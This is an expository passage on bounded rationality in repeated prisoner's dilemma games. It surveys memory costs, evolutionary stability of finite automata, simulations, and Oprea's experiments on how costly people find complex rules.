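The game lasts N rounds, and a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m. Using a machine with memory reduces a player's payoff by α. This reduction doesn't apply to tit for tat, which needs no memory because the machine receives the opponent's last move as input, like a Mealy machine. It is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat if α is at least 2δ^N, δ is greater than 0.5 and N is greater than 2.

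1. Defecting only in the last round gains 5 − 3 = 2, or 2δ^N after discounting. But the machine has to keep track of the round, so it pays α, which is at least as much.
2. Defecting earlier, in round k, gains 2δ^k and loses at least 6δ^(k+1) in the next round, because the opponent then defects.
3. A machine without memory might defect at random. It cannot tell the last round from the one before, so it is at least as likely to start defecting in round N − 1 as in round N. Adding the gain from the last round to the net result of starting one round earlier gives 2δ^N + 2δ^(N−1) − 6δ^N = δ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ), which is negative when δ exceeds 0.5.

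With δ at 0.9, the charge needed falls quickly as the game gets longer.

| Rounds | Smallest sufficient charge | Value of cooperating throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 26.9 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 27.0 |

The threshold falls because discounting shrinks the gain from the last round but not the charge for memory. Without discounting, the gain is 2 however long the game is, so Halpern and Pass need a charge that keeps growing with N. Such a charge is natural if the model charges for each bit of a counter. But at 0.1 per bit, the charge would reach 2 only in a game of about a million rounds. A ten-round laboratory game takes a few minutes, so players have little reason to discount, and the charge would have to be about 2 points, or 7 per cent of the 30 that each earns by cooperating.

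The result also depends on the machine reading its input for free. If there were any charge for following the opponent's moves, a player could avoid it by always cooperating, and the threat would disappear, as it does between two grim machines. Halpern and Pass note that the result still holds under other charges as long as machines as simple as tit for tat remain free.

Cooperation can survive even if only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. The charge must be higher than when both players are charged, because the charged player could otherwise gain by defecting in both of the last two rounds. For ten rounds and δ = 0.9, it must be at least about 1.47 instead of 0.70. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium in all these versions because it needs no memory.

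Like the account of first impressions, this explanation is only as good as the charges it assumes. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that suitable charges can make any strategy a program can carry out the best choice, whatever the other players do. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always gains 2, so a charge of 3 for defecting would "explain" cooperation. They defend such charges by arguing that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best because changing is a burden. That is true of many habits, but a theorist still does not know how large the burden is, and so cannot distinguish a good explanation from an invented one. Their better answer is that the charges in their examples are for memory or randomness, which an experimenter can vary.

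They propose running the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a counter that shows how many rounds remain, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If the players' behaviour changes, remembering the round number may have taken them effort. If it stays the same, that would count against the explanation. A change would be harder to interpret, since a counter also draws attention to the end of the game.

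The memory charge also predicts that cooperation depends on the length of the game, whereas backward induction predicts defection at any length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect initial cooperation. This counts against backward induction but gives the memory charge only weak support, because many other explanations also make cooperation depend on the parameters. The charge for counting rounds cannot explain cooperation in any experiment where the screen shows the round number.

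## Who chooses the machine: evolution, simulations and experiments

Models that penalize computation still ignore the computation needed to choose the machine, as Rubinstein did in 1986. They assume that a player who cannot count 100 rounds can find the best of perhaps 10^23 machines without effort. In his 1998 book, Rubinstein describes a related obstacle for the whole field, which is that theories of equilibrium assume people already know which equilibrium prevails.

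Letting players change machines during the game does not help. Rubinstein points out that a player who could freely swap machines every round would need only one state at a time. All the complexity would move into the rule for swapping.

### Deciding how to decide

A theorist could also count the effort of choosing the machine. But some methods of choosing a machine are better than others, so the player must first choose a method, then a method of choosing methods, and so on without end. Lipman (1991) studied this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

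In Lipman's example, a player can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The player knows the rule but not the answer, so Lipman treats the player as uncertain about a fact of arithmetic. Both answers seem possible to the player, and calculating means ruling out the impossible one.

Being able to calculate gives the player new options, but their results are uncertain too. Suppose the player thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. Running a program that tests it takes $30 worth of effort, and the player thinks the program has an even chance of working. For $5, an expert will tell the player beforehand whether the program will work.

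| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the $100 | $100 |
| Take the gamble | $100 |
| Run the program, then choose | $95 |
| Ask the expert, then run the program only if it works | $105 |

The player may also doubt the expert, and could pay someone else for a reference. Lipman therefore builds the list of options in stages, each adding every way of reducing the player's uncertainty about the options already listed. The list is complete when another stage would add nothing. Lipman shows that stages 1, 2, 3 and so on may never complete it, but that it always becomes complete if the construction continues beyond all the finite stages, in a "transfinite" sequence. The theorist, not the player, goes through these stages to describe the player's situation fully. The player then takes the option that seems best, because every way of thinking further is already on the list.

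Lipman's theorem shows that a theorist can assume an optimal choice of procedure without contradicting the idea of limited rationality. But the choice is optimal only given the player's perceptions, which may be badly mistaken and which the theorist has to specify. In machine games, the theorist makes the easiest assumption, that each player knows exactly how every machine would fare. The regress of choosing how to choose then stops at once, as Lipman notes it does for any perfectly rational player. His theorem gives no reason to think that real players have such knowledge.

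### Selection instead of design

Players need not work out which machines are good if bad ones disappear. Firms with poor rules may fail, and people may copy their more successful neighbours. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of invaders. Invaders must either earn less against residents than residents earn against each other, or earn the same against residents but less against other invaders than residents earn against invaders.

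Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, applied a modified version of this test to machines in the infinitely repeated game. It ranks machines first by their payoffs against residents, then by their payoffs against invaders, and uses the number of states only to break any remaining tie. They found that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round. Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibria, by contrast, include every payoff pair on two lines, down to the one from permanent defection.

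Permanent defection fails the modified test because a few grim players can invade it. Against a constant defector, grim loses a point in the first round and then defects, so both average 1, but two grim players average 3 with each other. Any population of identical machines that averages less than 3 can be invaded in a similar way.

1. The residents have no unused states, since an invader without those states would earn the same and be simpler.
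2. The invader opens with the move that residents do not make.
3. If the opponent opens in the same way, the invader has met its own kind and cooperates forever.
4. If the opponent is a resident, the unusual opening has sent it to one of the states it normally uses. The invader joins the residents' usual pattern from that point, and both get the usual average.

Grim does not survive either, because constant cooperators can replace it. A population can settle on the two-state machine that Binmore and Samuelson call tat for tit, which also appears in the equilibria with a tiny cost per state. It defects until its opponent defects and then cooperates. An invader can average 3 against it only if both machines eventually cooperate forever, in which case tat for tit also averages 3. No one-state machine can reach this mutual cooperation with it.

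### Why the stability test matters so much

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) reached the opposite conclusion with the standard test, in which a player weighs the machine's size together with its payoff in each encounter. Under this test, payoffs against invaders matter only if the invader's machine is the same size as the residents' and earns as much against them as they earn against each other. Always defecting passes the test because every other machine that averages a payoff of 1 against it is larger.

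No other machine passes. Tat for tit, for example, fails because another two-state machine, which defects once and then cooperates whatever happens, plays exactly as it does in a population of the two. The second machine can therefore spread by chance, and once it is common, constant defectors can exploit it.

Volij also modelled a population of learners whose machines have a capped number of states. In each period, every player samples fewer than half of the others and picks a best reply to what they did in the previous period. With probability 1, everyone ends up always defecting. These learners do not need to know the equilibrium, but they still have to compute a best reply to a mixture of machines, which Ben-Porath showed is hard when the mixture is large.

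Volij objects that the modified test can select a population in which every player would gain by switching machines. Suppose everyone uses a three-state machine that cooperates until the opponent's second defection and then defects forever. Each player would prefer a two-state machine that defects until its opponent first cooperates and then cooperates forever, because it is smaller and also averages 3 against the three-state machine. Yet if even one player in a million uses the smaller machine, the modified test favours the larger one. Two of the smaller machines defect against each other forever, so the larger machine's average payoff is 0.000002 higher.

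Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, replaced the tie-breaking rule with a small fixed cost per state and obtained a folk theorem. Cooper used neutral stability, which requires only that invaders do no better than residents. Volij argues that this criterion, not the kind of cost, explains the difference, because neutral stability also gives a folk theorem with the tie-breaking rule.

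| Test | Treatment of states | Long-run average in a stable population |
|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson's | break ties after all payoffs | 3 |
| Standard, as in Volij | count in every encounter | 1 |
| Neutral stability, as in Cooper | small cost each | close to any value from 1 to 3 |

van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, kept the small cost per state and let the game end after each round with some probability. With the standard payoffs, always defecting is the only equilibrium if the chance of another round is below 1/3. A machine that defects once and then cooperates, and starts again after any defection, needs a chance above 1/2. If it opens with two defections, it needs only about 0.37, because starting again is a heavier punishment. Such machines are neutrally stable if states cost little enough, but each has a twin that ignores defections and lets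 constant defectors in.

Permanent defection is the only outcome that is stable in the strict sense, but populations in the simulations often left it when each state lowered payoffs only slightly. To see why, suppose payoffs are long-run averages, each state lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, and a few grim players appear among constant defectors. Each grim player loses 0.01 for the extra state and gains 2 whenever the opponent is also grim, so grim spreads once more than 0.5 per cent of the population uses it. If each state lowers the payoff by 0.0001, the threshold is 0.005 per cent, which a population can easily cross by chance. The simulated populations moved among strategies with different levels of cooperation instead of settling on one.

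### Simulated populations

Van Veelen and García note that most evolutionary work on repeated games leaves out complexity costs. One example is John Miller's 1996 simulations, in which cooperative strategies tended to spread under certain conditions. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho (1996) added these costs and compared two kinds of them. The players were finite automata in a finitely repeated game, and a genetic algorithm produced each new generation by copying the more successful machines, recombining their parts and making random changes.

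In Ho's simulation, the population defected frequently at first and later came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size, but not when the penalty rose with the number of times a machine switched states. This fits the theory, since a penalty on size gives steady cooperators a reason to drop the states they use to punish defection, and a penalty on switching does not. Knowing only that complexity is penalised is therefore not enough to predict whether a population will cooperate.

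In a well-known simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cooperative strategies did well. Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes this to the simulation's limited set of strategies, which allowed many cooperative equilibria and none with defection. In Nachbar's simulations of the finitely repeated game, defectors eventually exploited cooperation and wiped it out, but partial cooperation could last for long periods.

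This can be slow. Suppose a population plays tit for tat for 100 rounds, except that one player in a thousand defects in the last round. That player earns 301 points instead of 300. If strategies multiply in proportion to their payoffs, last-round defectors need about 2,000 generations to make up half the population. Defecting in round 99 as well gives a noticeable advantage only by then. Cooperation in such a population after 500 generations would not mean that it was stable, and most human groups do not have 2,000 generations in which to learn a game.

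### What people pay to avoid a rule

Evolution explains how a population might arrive at a machine without calculating, but the outcome still depends on how hard the machines are to use. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea measured this difficulty directly in an experiment with 275 people, mostly undergraduates in California. Each participant carried out 14 rules defined as automata. For each rule, they saw 20 random letters one at a time and typed the required response after each. They earned $4 if they made no mistake in a randomly drawn task.

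Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept to carry out each rule again instead of typing the same letter over and over for $2. Someone who asked for $2.90 would give up as much as 90 cents to avoid the rule. The table describes five of the rules, with a and b as the random letters and x and y as the responses.

| Rule | States | Average price to avoid it | Participants who made a mistake |
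|---|---|---|---|
| x until b appears, then y forever (like grim) | 2 | $0.69 | 1% |
| x until b appears, then y until a appears, then start again (like tit for tat) | 2 | $1.00 | 8% |
| x until b has appeared three times, then y until a appears, then start again | 4 | $1.23 | 7% |
| x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a, then start again | 4 | $1.73 | 16% |
| the tit-for-tat rule, with two rounds of it written out as four steps | 4 as written, 2 needed | $1.79 | 9% |

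On average, an extra state raised the price by 24 cents, and an extra transition, beyond the minimum needed to reach every state, raised it by 12 cents. Rubinstein's choice to count states therefore captures the larger of the two costs. But more than 90 per cent of participants would give up some money to avoid a complex rule, whereas players with lexicographic preferences would never give up money to save states. A fixed deduction per state therefore describes these participants better than a tie-breaking rule. The deduction varied widely between people, and those with lower scores on cognitive tests tended to ask for more.

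The measurements do not support defining a strategy's size as the number of states in its smallest automaton. Participants put a slightly higher price on avoiding the long version of the tit-for-tat rule than on avoiding a rule that really needs four states. That price was also 79 cents higher than for the short version. They did not simplify the long version themselves. To know how hard a strategy is to follow, a theorist therefore has to know how the player thinks of it.

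Grim and tit for tat have the same number of states, but people found the rule like grim easier to follow. A state with no way out lowered the price people put on following a rule by about 20 cents, presumably because a player who reaches it can stop paying attention. The machine-game models usually count such a state the same as any other.

Extra states and transitions affected mistakes less than they affected prices. An extra state raised the chance of a mistake by about 3 percentage points, and an extra transition made no significant difference. A state with no way out lowered the chance by 14 points. Participants who made at most one mistake showed the same pattern of prices, so the prices mostly reflect dislike of the effort rather than fear of losing the reward.

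Practice also reduced the cost. After carrying out a complex rule ten more times, participants with few mistakes lowered their price by 48 cents, about as much as removing two states would. When Oprea replaced the letters but kept the rule's structure, only half of this reduction remained. The cost per state thus depends on how often a player has followed that rule, and may be almost zero for a long-standing habit.

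Another group saw all 20 letters at once and had to work out the last response in their heads. They asked for about 30 cents more per rule, which is more than the price of a state. This is relevant to the objection to machine games, because choosing a machine requires forecasting how an opponent's machine will behave. Machine games leave out the effort of forecasting, although people find it harder than following a rule of their own.

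Rubinstein's results depend on the assumption that keeping a punishment in reserve is a burden even if it is never used. Oprea's prices do not test this assumption, because the random letters soon sent participants into most of the states.

### The strategies people use in repeated games

Oprea used the prices to estimate the cost of 18 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared the estimates with results from earlier experiments. The cheapest five are always cooperating, always defecting, grim, tit for tat, and a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. None needs more than two states. According to a review by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette that Oprea cites, these five account for more than three-quarters of the strategies in most studies that estimated them. Always defecting, grim and tit for tat alone account for more than 70 per cent in most cases.

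People use larger machines when they have a reason to. In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer sometimes changed a player's move at random, which can lead to long rounds of retaliation under tit for tat. Most participants used more complex strategies, such as waiting for two or three defections before punishing, but few did so without the random changes. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that people abandon permanent defection more often when cooperation pays more or the game is likely to last longer.

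Such comparisons cannot show whether people choose simple strategies because they have fewer states to track or because of other advantages, such as being easier for a partner to recognise. Oprea describes an experiment by Jones (2014) that comes closer to separating these explanations. Jones altered the prisoner's dilemma so that any cooperative strategy needed more states, and participants cooperated less. This result is consistent with the finding in *Complexity and Procedural Choice* that people adopt more complex rules when a computer tracks past events for them.

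The popularity of grim and tit for tat is harder to reconcile with Rubinstein's conclusion that players drop unused threats. Many people evidently keep a punishing state, perhaps because laboratory partners sometimes defect, so the state gets used, or because one extra state is a small burden compared with the loss from being exploited. Either explanation is closer to Kalai and Neme's model, in which players allow for mistakes, than to one in which everyone expects play to go exactly to plan.

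The evidence is weakest for the cost of remembering the round number, which explanations of cooperation in finite games rely on. Rubinstein defends a cost of counting by asking whether the reader has ever received an instruction to turn right at the seventeenth intersection. But at 24 cents for each state of a counter, it would take about $24 to get someone to count to 100, which is hard to believe.

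Oprea's participants did not count in this way, and seem instead to have kept a single running count in memory. The rule that waits for b to appear three times has as many states and transitions as the hardest four-state rule, but people asked 50 cents less to carry it out, about as much as two extra states add to the price of a rule. Oprea compares the running count to a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack of symbols that it can add to and remove from. Hiding all but the latest letter and response made no significant difference to the price of a rule.

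Oprea's results fit Halpern and Pass's fixed charge for any use of memory better than a charge for every state of a counter. However, Oprea tested counting only up to three, and longer counts may well be harder. The round-counter experiment that Halpern and Pass proposed would be a more direct test.
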